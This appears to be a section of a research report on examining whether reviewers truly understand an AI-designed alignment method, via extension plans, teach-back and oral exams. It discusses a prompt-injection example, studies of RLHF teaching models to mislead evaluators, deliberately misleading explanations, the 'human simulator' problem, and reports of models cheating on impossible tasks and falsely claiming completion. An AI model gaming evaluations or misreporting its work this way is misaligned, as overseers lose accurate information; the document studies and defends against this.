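Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing trains a model to stick to the answers it gives when it isn't under pressure. The sample question about transfer, which involves a model that obeys instructions hidden in web pages, can be expanded into a full extension test. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a page, the page contains the sentence "Recommend our hotel instead", and the model recommends the hotel.

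The examinee gets the description of the original method and has an afternoon to write a plan without AI. A programmer then carries out the plan. In it, the examinee has to explain what they would do with each part of the method.

| Part of the original | In a good extension | In a superficial copy |
|---|---|---|
| Saved answers without pressure | The model's summaries of the same pages without hidden instructions | Its answers to factual questions |
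| True and false statements in identical texts | The same instruction, once from the user and once inside the page | False statements planted in web pages |
| Harmless formatting instructions | Formatting instructions from the user only | Formatting instructions anywhere, including in the page |
| Frozen layers that may store facts | Optional, since the new problem isn't about facts | Kept because the original had them |

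The third row is a good test of whether people understand the formatting examples. In the original method, these examples stop the model from learning to ignore whatever text comes with a question. If someone copies them carelessly, they would reward the model for obeying instructions in the page, the behaviour the training is supposed to remove. A person who knows what the examples are for will see this, but one who remembers only that they protect the model's other abilities may not.

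The examiner can score the result as the share of user instructions that the trained model obeys minus the share of page instructions that it obeys. A model that obeys every instruction or ignores every instruction scores zero. As with the prediction questions, the untrained model must score low enough to leave room for improvement.

A good alignment researcher might come up with most of the left-hand plan without having read about Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing at all, which is a serious problem for this test. The best human proposal against deception had the same core idea. So the examiner needs a control group of equally experienced people who get the new problem and are told only that training on a couple of thousand target answers worked well for a similar one. Markers then score all the plans without knowing who wrote them. If the two groups do equally well, the task measures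 general research skill and the examiner should find another problem.

The examinee should also say where the extension will fail. The paired examples teach the model to use an instruction's location as a proxy for whether the user wants it followed. This usually works, but if a user writes "Follow the recipe on this page and tell me how long it takes", the user wants the model to follow the page's instructions, and the trained model may well ignore them. An examinee who predicts this before the first training run could add pairs in which the page stays the same and only the user's request changes. This would apply the original method's central idea to a case that its description doesn't mention.

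## Asking people to teach the method to someone else

Many people who understand a method never find a new use for it, but most should be able to explain it. In a teach-back, the examinee explains the method in their own words, either to an examiner who asks questions or to a new learner who then takes a test.

The idea goes back to Gordon Pask, a British psychologist who developed what he called conversation theory in the 1970s. A teacher and a pupil can wrongly believe that they agree about a topic, so Pask wanted pupils to express their understanding in a form that an observer could record. They had to explain how to do something, and also why it works, by relating it to other things they knew. With binary search, a pupil might say "look at the middle entry" to explain how, and "each look halves what is left" to explain why.

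### What teach-back does for patients

Doctors and nurses use a simpler version. A nurse explains how to take a medicine, asks the patient to repeat the instructions in their own words, corrects any mistakes, and asks again until the patient gets it right. Asking "Do you understand?" works less well because people often say yes when they don't (Tasmanian Department of Health and Human Services, *Checking understanding*). *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77 per cent of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57 per cent of the patients could recall it correctly.

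Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back and counted 19 as successes. They rated seven of the 20 as weak, and some of the successes had little to do with understanding, such as lower anxiety around a caesarean. The evidence on how long the knowledge lasts is mixed. In one study of people with diabetes, those who did a teach-back remembered more immediately afterwards but no more two weeks later. In another study, the teach-back group still remembered more after six weeks.

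Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, were stricter and accepted only randomised trials. They found nine, with 1,299 participants. The best evidence is for giving children the right dose of medicine. In one trial, 30 per cent of carers in the teach-back group made a dosing error at home, compared with 54 per cent of those given ordinary counselling. But the teach-back group also got picture-based instructions and a demonstration, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from teach-back. The most direct test of teach-back by itself involved 85 carers who were learning how much toothpaste to use. Adding teach-back to visual aids made no clear difference.

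In the dosing trial, about 93 per cent of the teach-back group could state the right dose, but 30 per cent still made an error when they measured it out. Most of these errors must have been small, since the average error across the group was 1 per cent, and some carers may have had the instructions in front of them when they stated the dose. Even so, an examiner should ask people to use what they have just explained.

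These trials tested whether teach-back helps people learn, but an examiner needs to know whether it can distinguish people who understand from those who don't. The medical version is badly suited to this because it continues until the patient succeeds. In a small study that Talevski and colleagues include, 86 per cent of 42 patients used an inhaler correctly after one round and all of them did after a second, so their scores no longer distinguished between them. Şenol and colleagues note that the purpose of teach-back is to check how clearly the clinician explained things, rather than what the patient knows. In a test, the examiner has to mark the first attempt before correcting anything.

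### Questions from an examiner

In the first form of the test, the examinee explains the method without notes to an examiner who knows it well. The examiner works through a fixed list of topics, asking several types of question, such as justification and transfer, and using three kinds of follow-up.

- If an answer is vague, the examiner asks what it means. Someone might say that the planted statements in Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing "ground the model in truth". The examiner asks what the model does differently once it is "grounded".
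- If an answer only describes a step, the examiner asks why the method needs it.
- If an answer gives a reason, the examiner asks "what if" about a change that the written account doesn't discuss.

Follow-up questions should not contain the answer. "So without the true statements it would just contradict everything?" invites the examinee to say yes, and an examiner hoping for a good answer can easily ask such questions by accident. Writing the follow-ups beforehand helps. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews oral exams in computing and reports that their consistency depends on having a script.

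The same marking rule can apply to every topic. Here it is for the question of why the training includes true planted statements.

| Marks | What the examinee does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives a wrong reason or none, even after follow-ups | "They teach the model more facts" |
| 1 | Repeats the account but can't take it further | "They make the response depend on truth", then the same again when asked how |
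| 2 | Gives the right reason | "With only false statements, it could learn to contradict everything" |
| 3 | Also works out what follows from a change | "If the true ones were all about capitals and the false ones all about chemistry, it could go by the subject" |

Two people should mark recordings or transcripts separately. Recordings also show whether the examiner asked the follow-ups. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study in which junior doctors believed they used teach-back 60 per cent of the time but actually used it 2.5 per cent of the time.

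The simplest measure of whether markers agree is the share of answers to which they give the same mark, but that share can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if each marker gave out the same mix of marks at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

Suppose two markers each pass or fail 50 answers. They both pass 25, both fail 17, and disagree on eight, with each marker passing four that the other fails. They agree 84 per cent of the time. Each passes 58 per cent of the answers, so Pₑ = 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.51 and kappa is 0.67, which is good by the usual rules of thumb. Now suppose they both pass 42 answers, never both fail the same answer, and split the other eight as before. They still agree 84 per cent of the time, but each now passes 92 per cent of the answers,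 so Pₑ is 0.85 and kappa is −0.09. The markers show no sign of recognising the same bad answers.

Şenol and colleagues had a milder version of this when all three rated the trials in their review for bias. They all agreed on 64 of 70 ratings (91 per cent). Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for three or more markers, was 1.0 on two of their five criteria but 0.56 on another. On that criterion, they ended up giving 13 of 14 results the same rating, so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement.

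If the marks run from 0 to 3, the examiner can measure agreement between markers with weighted kappa, which treats a 0 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3. The calculation should use the marks given before the markers talk to each other.

### Teaching a newcomer who then takes a test

An examiner who knows the method can read more into an answer than the examinee said. If someone says that the planted statements make the model's responses "truth-conditional", the examiner recognises the phrase and fills in the rest. A newcomer can't fill in the rest, so they may write the phrase down but have no idea what to say when asked what happens if the true statements are missing.

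The second form of the test makes use of this.

1. The examinee studies the AI's account of the method and then hands it back.
2. The examiner recruits people who know some machine learning but have never seen the account, and splits them at random into newcomers, readers and a control group.
3. The examinee teaches the newcomers for 45 minutes without AI, and they can ask whatever they like. Meanwhile, the readers study the AI's account, and the control group gets only a short sheet of facts about the method.
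4. All three groups take the same test alone. It consists of held-out questions, which neither the examinee nor the writer of the account has seen.

Researchers looking for new chess ideas in AlphaZero applied the same principle to a machine. They kept only the ideas that helped a weaker version of the program.

Fluent repetition isn't enough for an examinee to do well, because the newcomers soon ask questions that go beyond the text, and the test also covers more than the text. But someone who could recite the whole account from memory would still give the newcomers about as much as the readers got, so the examiner needs the readers' score for comparison.

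Suppose the control group gets 40 per cent of the questions right (B) and the readers get 60 per cent (R). If the examinee's newcomers get 55 per cent (N), the examinee has passed on

(N − B) / (R − B) = 15/20 = 75 per cent

of what the account was worth. This fraction becomes meaningless if the account hardly helped its readers, because the bottom is then close to zero, so it makes sense to look at the scores as well. In each of these cases, the control group scores 40.

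| Readers | Newcomers | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | The examinee explained something that the account leaves out |
| 60 | 59 | The examinee passed on the account, perhaps without understanding it |
| 60 | 43 | The examinee misunderstood the account or taught it badly |
| 60 | 25 | The examinee taught something false |
| 41 | 65 | The account was no use, and the examinee worked the method out some other way |
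| 25 | 25 | The account is false, and the examinee repeated it |

It takes several newcomers to tell these patterns apart. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and there are 20 readers, the difference between a single newcomer and the readers' average has a standard error of about 15 points, so a newcomer who scores 75 may just be quick. With five newcomers, the standard error falls to 7.5 points. A lead of 15 points is then fairly good evidence, but a difference of 5 points, such as 55 against 60, could easily be luck. The examiner needs to test the readers and the control group only once and can reuse their scores for every examinee.

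An AI could play the newcomer in a rehearsal. Mollick, Mollick and colleagues (2026), in *Primer*, describe an experimental teaching system with a mode in which people explain a concept to a simulated character, who asks questions and misunderstands things. Such a rehearsal may well expose gaps before the real test. Testing the character afterwards would show much less, because the language model behind it already has a lot of knowledge about machine learning and could answer questions about things the examinee never explained.

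### Answering for work that an AI did

Software projects already ask for something like the first form. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers (programs that turn source code into machine instructions), lets contributors use any AI tools, but they must read and review everything the AI wrote before asking others to look at it, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. The policy was still a draft in January 2026, when *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kleckner, 2026) reported positive feedback from the project's council.

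LLVM also strongly recommends that people write the description of a change themselves, including the reasons for it and anything they are unsure about. It discourages them from passing a reviewer's questions to a language model, and forbids using AI to fix the easy problems it sets aside for beginners to learn from. The policy is mainly meant to save reviewers' time, because a contributor who has to understand a patch before submitting it does work that a volunteer would otherwise have to do.

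This has obvious gaps as a test of understanding. LLVM sets no standard for a good answer, and the discussion takes place in writing, where a reviewer can't see who or what is answering. A proof can partly substitute for the test. One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution is a patch that comes with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change to a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. A reviewer of an alignment method has no such proof and so has to rely more on the answers.

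Universities have gone back to oral exams because written work no longer shows who did the thinking. Gecker (2026) reported that students in a biomedical engineering class at Cornell have to defend their work to an instructor without even pen and paper. VnExpress' *AI rise in classroom pushes professors back to old-style oral exams* reported that Panos Ipeirotis at New York University found that many students struggled to explain work they had handed in. He then had a voice AI question them about their own projects and cases from the course.

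*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes oral exams conducted by a voice AI with 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 the following spring. Three language models marked each transcript separately, then read one another's marks and revised their own. Marking cost less than a dollar per exam, and a subscription covered the conversations. Two human examiners who each spent half an hour on each of 36 students would need 36 hours between them.

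AI has made oral exams cheap, but the marks may not reflect understanding. Checking this would require comparing them with results on another test, such as predictions about altered cases. The three models' final agreement is weak evidence that the marks are accurate, since each model had seen the others' marks and they may all make the same mistakes.

Cost is a smaller problem for an alignment method, because an organisation may need to examine only the few people who will decide whether to use it. Nerves may be a bigger problem. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* cites work on courses with hundreds of students in which stress fell after the first oral exam, so a practice interview on a different method seems worthwhile.

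### Good talkers, poor teachers and false accounts

A good teacher can do well on this test with only a shallow knowledge of the method. If they explain the account clearly and choose helpful examples, their newcomers may even beat the readers on anything the account covers. To check the teacher's own understanding, the examiner can ask a "what if" question that the account doesn't help with. For example, what if a hidden instruction had told the model to please the user while the agent was collecting the model's unpressured answers? Someone who has learned only that the saved answers are "the honest ones" will expect the training to work as before, but someone who knows why the agent collected them without pressure will see that the training would now teach the model to stick to its flattering answers.

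Experts can fail in the opposite way, by skipping steps that seem too obvious to mention. The newcomers they teach then do badly, even though the experts do well on prediction questions and planted faults. The examiner can show an expert a mistake made by one of their newcomers, such as "the method makes the model honest by teaching it facts", and ask what is wrong with it. Even an expert who teaches poorly should be able to reply that the targets are the model's own answers, so it isn't learning facts from them. A low newcomer score still matters if the organisation is counting on that expert to brief everyone else.

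Medical teach-back can't detect a false explanation, because a patient passes by repeating what the nurse said, even if the nurse gave the wrong dose. The same could happen with the agent's claim that Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing would generalise "without a capability tax". If that claim is false, the examinee could still teach it to the newcomers, they could repeat it, and an examiner who has read only the mini-paper would give everyone full marks.

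The best follow-up questions here are "How do you know?" and then "Which measurement would show that it's wrong?" Someone who is just repeating the account can only point back to the mini-paper. A better answer is that the claim was a prediction, because the agent wrote it before training anything, and that an instruction-following test could refute it. Someone who has also seen the results can add that the trained model scored about ten points lower on such a test, although for one method a drop of that size could be chance.

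The examiner should mark the newcomers' test against results from trained models wherever these exist, not against the account of the method. Newcomers then lose marks for repeating a false claim, however well they were taught it. If nobody has measured the relevant result, the examiner must rely on their own judgement, and the examiner may have learned the method from the same text as the examinee.

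## How an AI that writes the explanations can raise scores without raising understanding

The examinee and the examiner may both have learned the method from an AI's explanations. The AI can mislead them without any intent to deceive if somebody keeps the explanations that lead to good test results, or trains the AI to write more like them. Features that raise scores then become more common, whether or not they help anyone understand.

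Suppose an AI writes 20 accounts of Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, a large group of readers takes a test on each, and the organisation keeps the account with the best average score. The accounts differ in how well they convey the mechanism, which moves scores by a standard deviation of 3 points. They also differ in everything else that affects the score, such as a sentence that happens to answer a question, and this moves scores by 6 points. If the two influences are independent and follow bell curves, the winner will score about 12.5 points above the average account. The share of that lead that comes from better understanding is

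3² / (3² + 6²) = 20 per cent,

or 2.5 points. Nobody has cheated, and the winning account really is a little better than the others. But its lead looks five times as large as it is.

Bowkis and colleagues propose training AI systems in roughly this way. One agent would condense a large body of alignment research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and developers could train the first agent to raise the second one's score. Human reviewers would have much less to read, but unless the developers prevented it, the first agent could also raise that score by slipping the conclusions into the new studies.

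### Giving the answers away

An AI that writes the explanations can raise scores through answer leakage, where an explanation gives away the test answers without conveying how the method works. For example, an explanation of the honesty method might include the sentence "Without the true planted statements, the model contradicts true claims." Readers who remember it will correctly predict what happens when the examiner removes those statements. They may still not know what would happen if all the true statements were twice as long as the false ones, which would let the model tell them apart by length.

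An early study, by Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, showed how much leakage can distort a score. Small language models answered multiple-choice questions that needed common sense, and explained their answers. Another small model then predicted each answer from the question and the explanation. The researchers counted an explanation as leaking if the predictor could get the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. They worked out the simulatability gain separately for the two kinds of explanation and gave both equal weight:

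adjusted gain = ½ (gain when the explanation leaks + gain when it doesn't).

The predictor was right 92 per cent of the time with one model's explanations and 90 per cent of the time with explanations written by people. But the adjusted gain was −1.3 points for the model's explanations, with a margin of error of 4 points, compared with +14.7 points for the human ones. Any gain from the model's explanations when they leaked was offset by a loss of about the same size when they didn't.

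Leaking the answer doesn't make an explanation bad. About 85 per cent of the human explanations leaked it, since it is hard to justify an answer without hinting at it. But when an explanation leaks the answer, a high score doesn't show whether the explanation did anything besides give the answer away.

Hase and colleagues also trained an explainer and a predictor together, so that the explainer would learn to make its answers predictable. They penalised explanations that leaked the answer, because restating it would otherwise have been an easy way to succeed. In one case the penalty only reduced leakage from 86 to 75 per cent. With this joint training, only one of four changes in the adjusted gain was statistically significant. The models were weak by today's standards. A current model might do better, but it might also find less obvious ways to leak the answer.

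### Coaching for the expected questions

Keeping exam questions secret stops an AI from copying the answers into its explanation, but the AI can still learn what examiners usually ask. If nearly every exam on a training method asks why each kind of example is included, an AI trained on past scores will learn to give a clear, short reason for each, in words that markers accept. If no exam has asked what to do with a model that gives a different answer every time, the AI has no incentive to explain that. Its readers will pass the exam but get stuck the first time they work with such a model.

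The best evidence for this comes from a programming experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. In a pilot study, people checked programs with two or three simple tests on average. The researchers therefore rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

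Training raised the share of programs that the students approved by 14 percentage points, but hardly changed the share that were correct. The students approved 30 per cent of the wrong programs before training and 48 per cent after it. With only ten students, the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049), although nine of them made more mistakes after the training.

Although the model had never seen the students' tests, some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test. One wrong program passed every test the student wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set for that problem. Before the training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set.

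So an AI can, in effect, have prepared for a question it has never seen. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's output became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the harm came from a narrow, predictable check, and that training doesn't inevitably make a model more misleading.

### A simple account that fits the tested cases

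Readers can score equally well on a test with a true account or a false one if both lead to the same answers. "Training makes the model tell the truth" is shorter and easier to remember than the true account of the honesty method, and it leads to wrong answers only on topics where the model's ordinary answer is false. If those are 5 per cent of topics, a reader who applies the false account perfectly will average 95 per cent. A random test of 40 topics has a 13 per cent chance (0.95⁴⁰) of including none of them. If readers make more mistakes applying the longer, true account, they may score lower with it. An AI trained on their scores would then learn to write the false one.

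Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation can match a system's decisions almost perfectly and still hide what matters most about it. They built a classifier that labelled defendants as risky or safe to release on bail. It used race and gender, and ignored whether the defendant had been in jail or had missed a court date before. Law students had told them that a good system should do the reverse. They then generated an explanation that left out race and gender and included the jail record and missed court dates. The explanation still agreed with the classifier on 98.2 per cent of cases, because the other facts about a defendant were correlated with race and gender.

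Forty-one law students each saw either the classifier's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it. Nine per cent of those who saw the real rules said yes, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw the misleading explanation, even though a note warned them that it described correlations and not causes. Another explanation matched the classifier about equally well but mentioned race and gender, and only 10 per cent of those who saw it said yes. Each group had only about ten students, but a gap between 9 and 88 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

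Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can still mislead when it matches the classifier's answers perfectly. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. The classifier answers yes when x₂ ≥ 0, but the explanation gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0. The two rules agree on every ordinary case, so an examiner can't use those cases to distinguish them. The rules can give different answers only when the measurements differ, as when somebody changes x₂ and leaves x₁ alone.

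The researchers designed this explanation to mislead. Their study shows that such explanations exist and that people with relevant training believe them, but it doesn't show that an AI would arrive at one just by trying to raise scores.

### Fluent writing that raises confidence

In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to write terribly too and emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal". He was talking about proofs, but the same applies to descriptions of training methods. An agent can justify freezing some layers of a model with a citation and a calm, technical sentence, whether or not freezing them helps.

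Wen and colleagues tested the effect of persuasive text in a second experiment. A model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The researchers trained the model with two rewards, one that imitated human judgements of such arguments and one based on what chatbot users generally prefer.

| Reward | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
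|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| General preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Passing two simple tests (the programming experiment) | 30% | 48% |

After training, the model's answers were barely more accurate, but its arguments for wrong answers were better. The model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments were more consistent. In one case, the model made up economic statistics, and the reader gave them as a reason for agreeing.

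Three minutes is very little time for a passage of several thousand words, so reviewers who have days should do better. Newer studies suggest that the basic problem persists in later models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent, but also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including empty rhetoric and claims that are literally true but leave a false impression.

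In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated their trust in an AI's answers to exam questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Every answer came with an explanation that supported it, but most of the answers were wrong. When people gave the explanation as the reason for their rating, they trusted wrong answers (4.53) about as much as right ones (4.59). This comparison overstates the problem, because people who noticed a mistake would often have given their own knowledge as the reason instead, which excluded those ratings from the comparison. When people gave their own knowledge as the reason, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

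On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. An alignment researcher reading an AI's explanation of its method is therefore probably least likely to be misled about familiar material, such as how training on target answers works, and most likely to be misled about whatever is new in the method.

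A good record can make an AI's false explanations more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants talked people into false answers in conversations averaging little more than a minute, and the researchers found no evidence that true claims were more persuasive than false ones. Assistants that had been helpful in earlier rounds were more persuasive than those that had been unhelpful. So reviewers who have read ten accurate explanations by the same AI will probably be less suspicious of the eleventh.

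In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or how much people earned, with an AI's prediction to help them. People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their decisions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the explanation made them more willing to follow the AI's wrong predictions, by at least as much as its right ones. More persuasive wording didn't increase reliance any further, and the most extreme version seemed to put people off. This fits with Fan and colleagues' finding that the most persuasive explanations generally combined a neutral tone with citations, statistics or formal proofs, so the writing to worry about looks like an ordinary research paper.

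Fluent, confident wording can raise approval, people's ratings of their own understanding, and perhaps the marks an examiner gives them for repeating a well-turned phrase. But it won't help anyone predict what happens when the formatting examples are missing, so it won't raise scores on tests that ask for such predictions.

### Shaping the questions and the marking

If examiners and examinees learn the method from the same account, the account's emphasis shapes the exam. If it spends two pages on planted statements and one line on the saved answers, the exam will probably have a similar balance. If it never mentions that a saved answer can be false, an examiner who has read nothing else may not think to ask about a model that mistakenly gives Istanbul as the capital of Turkey.

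Selection could produce this omission by itself. When an account includes the warning, examiners write harder questions, so its readers score lower than readers of an account without it. An organisation that chooses between the two accounts by their readers' scores will keep the one that leaves out the warning.

Something similar happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The students found them hard to follow and relied on tests they wrote, the kind of check the model had learned to pass. The researchers measured the change in the code but inferred its effect on the students from comments and individual cases, so the evidence for that effect is weaker than the approval figures.

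People's ratings of explanations are vulnerable too. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. High ratings were linked most strongly to whether the explanation gave away the answer, more than to whether it helped the predictor when the question was also visible. The effect was small, about a fifth of a point for the common-sense questions, but a training process that runs for thousands of rounds can exploit small preferences.

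An answer key can also repeat the account's untested claims. Having a second AI mark the answers won't necessarily help, because Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents with the same weights, training data or reward model tend to make related mistakes. They also expect agents to eventually invent the measures that other agents optimize, so a flaw in one measure would spread to all the research that uses it. If an AI defined what counts as understanding a method, a flaw in its definition would likewise affect every exam that used it.

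### Reporting what people would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model of the vault may record that the diamond is gone, but anyone watching the screen would think it was still there.

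The developers want to get at that information, so they train a part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault. For training they use situations in which people are sure of the answer. The reporter can learn at least two strategies that fit all of these examples:

- It can find the answer in the AI's internal model and put it into words. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call this a direct translator.
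- It can work out what a person who saw the camera footage would believe, and report that. They call this a human simulator.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people would be wrong, which is when the developers most need the reporter. Mistakes in the training examples make this worse. If people mislabel 2 per cent of the examples in a predictable way, the direct translator matches 98 per cent of the labels and the human simulator matches all of them, so training favours the human simulator.

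An AI that writes explanations for an exam is in a similar position. It may have learned from hundreds of training runs that the honesty method makes some models stick to false answers. If the examiners believe the method makes models truthful, an explanation that matches this belief will score higher than an accurate one.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked whether a training scheme could fail in any plausible situation. They did not claim that real systems would become human simulators. Training might produce the direct translator first, because predicting what a person will believe could take more work than reporting information the system already has. But a very capable AI might represent the world in terms so unlike ours that translating them would be harder than predicting our beliefs. Which strategy is easier to learn probably depends on the system and the subject. Wen and colleagues'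 results look a little like human simulation, since the trained model's programs passed the checks that people would make. But that model could have learned which mistakes simple tests miss without representing anybody's beliefs.

### Why the remaining errors are hard to find

Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to concentrate an AI's errors where reviewers miss them. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if the AI makes no more mistakes than before.

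Suppose an AI's explanations of training methods contain 20 errors. Ten are obvious, like a wrong batch size, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of them. The other ten are subtle, such as calling the saved answers "the truth", and reviewers catch 10 per cent. The reviewers therefore find ten errors and miss ten. Training penalises the errors they find, so the AI learns mainly to avoid obvious ones. If two of its next 20 errors are obvious and 18 are subtle, the reviewers will find about four and miss about 16. Because they find fewer than half as many errors as before, they may well conclude that the AI has improved.

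Some of this has happened on a small scale. Wen and colleagues noticed that people often looked first for lines that could make a program crash on unusual inputs, for example by reading past the end of a list. After training, the model made fewer such mistakes, but its programs were hardly more likely to be correct.

For research by current AI systems, the evidence is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. Pressure to succeed can therefore produce false reports. But the companies caught these ones, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to find. It is reasonable to predict, though not yet established, that errors will become harder to find as the work gets harder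 to check. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents produce research quickly, so reviewers may have to hurry.

### From single answers to whole methods

In nearly all of these experiments, people or models judged a single answer, program or classifier, usually within minutes. None tested whether experts understood a whole research method that an AI had been trained to explain. The closest may be Karvonen and colleagues' study, in which trained explanations of a model's behaviour misled the strongest predictors, but the predictors were language models.

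Reviewers of an AI-designed method have more time than the people in these studies and know the field better, and they can read the code or retrain the model to check a doubtful claim. But an AI explaining a method has far more choice about what to emphasise or leave out than one arguing for a single answer. And retraining a small model can't settle claims about future, more capable ones.

The danger also depends on how strongly anyone has selected the explanations for readers' test scores. Chen and colleagues had no scores from human readers to choose between their agents' mini-papers. Claude's general training may have made the mini-paper on the honesty method more persuasive than it should be, but the mini-paper has not been tuned to an exam. That would change if an organisation tested its reviewers and used their scores to decide which AI writes the next explanation.

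## Building tests that such an AI cannot easily influence

An AI's explanations can raise people's test scores without improving their understanding. An organisation can prevent most of the ways this happens by controlling who sees what, and in which order.

| Rule | Reason | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the explanation before anyone writes questions | It can't give away answers to questions that don't exist yet | Correcting a mistake later disrupts the test | The AI can anticipate common questions |
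| Take the answers from experiments that nobody has run yet | Neither the explainer nor the examiner has an answer to pass on | Computing time | Some claims, such as those about future models, have no safe experiment |
| Take the explanation away before the test | Readers can't look the answers up | The test partly measures memory | Readers can memorise a short list of likely answers |
| Keep the explainer, the examiner and the marker separate | A mistake in the account is less likely to end up in the answer key | Several people or systems have to learn the method | They may all overlook the same thing |
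| Test again after a delay | Readers can rely less on remembered wording | Some people don't come back | A simple false account is easy to remember, and people can ask an AI about the method in the meantime |
| Never train or choose an explainer by the test scores | The scores remain a fair measure | The organisation gives up its best evidence of which explanations work | Training on general human approval can have a similar effect |

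Chen and colleagues already follow the first rule by freezing their agents' mini-papers before training. If someone finds a mistake in a frozen account during a test, the examiner can send every reader the same correction and drop the questions the mistake affects.

For the second rule, the examinees should answer before a programmer runs the experiments, as in the test with altered methods, so that nobody can leak a result.

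Separating the roles is difficult. Chen and colleagues kept their held-out data under a user account that the agents had no permission to read, and their evaluator sent back only overall scores. An examiner can protect held-out questions in the same way. But the monitor that approved the agents' code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could easily have missed the same problems as the agents.

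The last rule is the most demanding, and Chen and colleagues' choice of tests suggests a compromise. Their agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then used a benchmark the agents never saw to choose which of the leading methods to study further, and they didn't use the final audit to choose anything. An organisation could likewise improve explanations with one set of questions, choose among the best with a second, and judge its reviewers only on a third. The third set should use a different kind of test, such as finding planted faults if the first two sets test predictions. Otherwise, the explainer may have learned to prepare readers for the kind of question used to judge them. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

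### What readers can do once the explanation is gone

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-developed version of the third rule. A student, which can be a person or a model, learns to predict a teacher's decisions from examples with explanations. It then predicts new decisions without explanations. The value of the explanations is the difference in accuracy between this student and one that learned from the same examples alone.

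In an extreme case, an explanation that stays available could give away the answer by highlighting the first word of a text whenever the answer is no and the second word whenever it is yes. A student who noticed this would get every answer right and learn nothing about the reasons. Researchers call this a Trojan explanation, and it is useless once the student has to work without it.

In one experiment, people labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported each label. A student language model trained on 600 reviews predicted 75.5 per cent of new labels correctly. When the researchers also trained it to pay attention to the highlighted passages, it reached 81.5 per cent, slightly more than with 1,200 reviews and no highlights (81.1). But a second way of using the same highlights gave only 75.2 per cent with 600 reviews, so the measured value of an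 explanation depends on how the student uses it.

The design by Pruthi and colleagues has a loophole, because an explanation could give the student all of the teacher's internal settings, and the student would then predict perfectly. They limited explanations to forms that people can read, and used students built differently from the teacher. A milder version of the loophole can arise when an account of a training method lists the likely effect of every change. The examiner should therefore check the frozen account and avoid questions that it answers directly.

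Most of the students in this work were models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that Pruthi and colleagues' automated results differed significantly from those of their own study with people. The design is worth copying for a test of reviewers, but its rankings of explanation techniques may not apply to them.

### Misunderstandings that nobody has thought of

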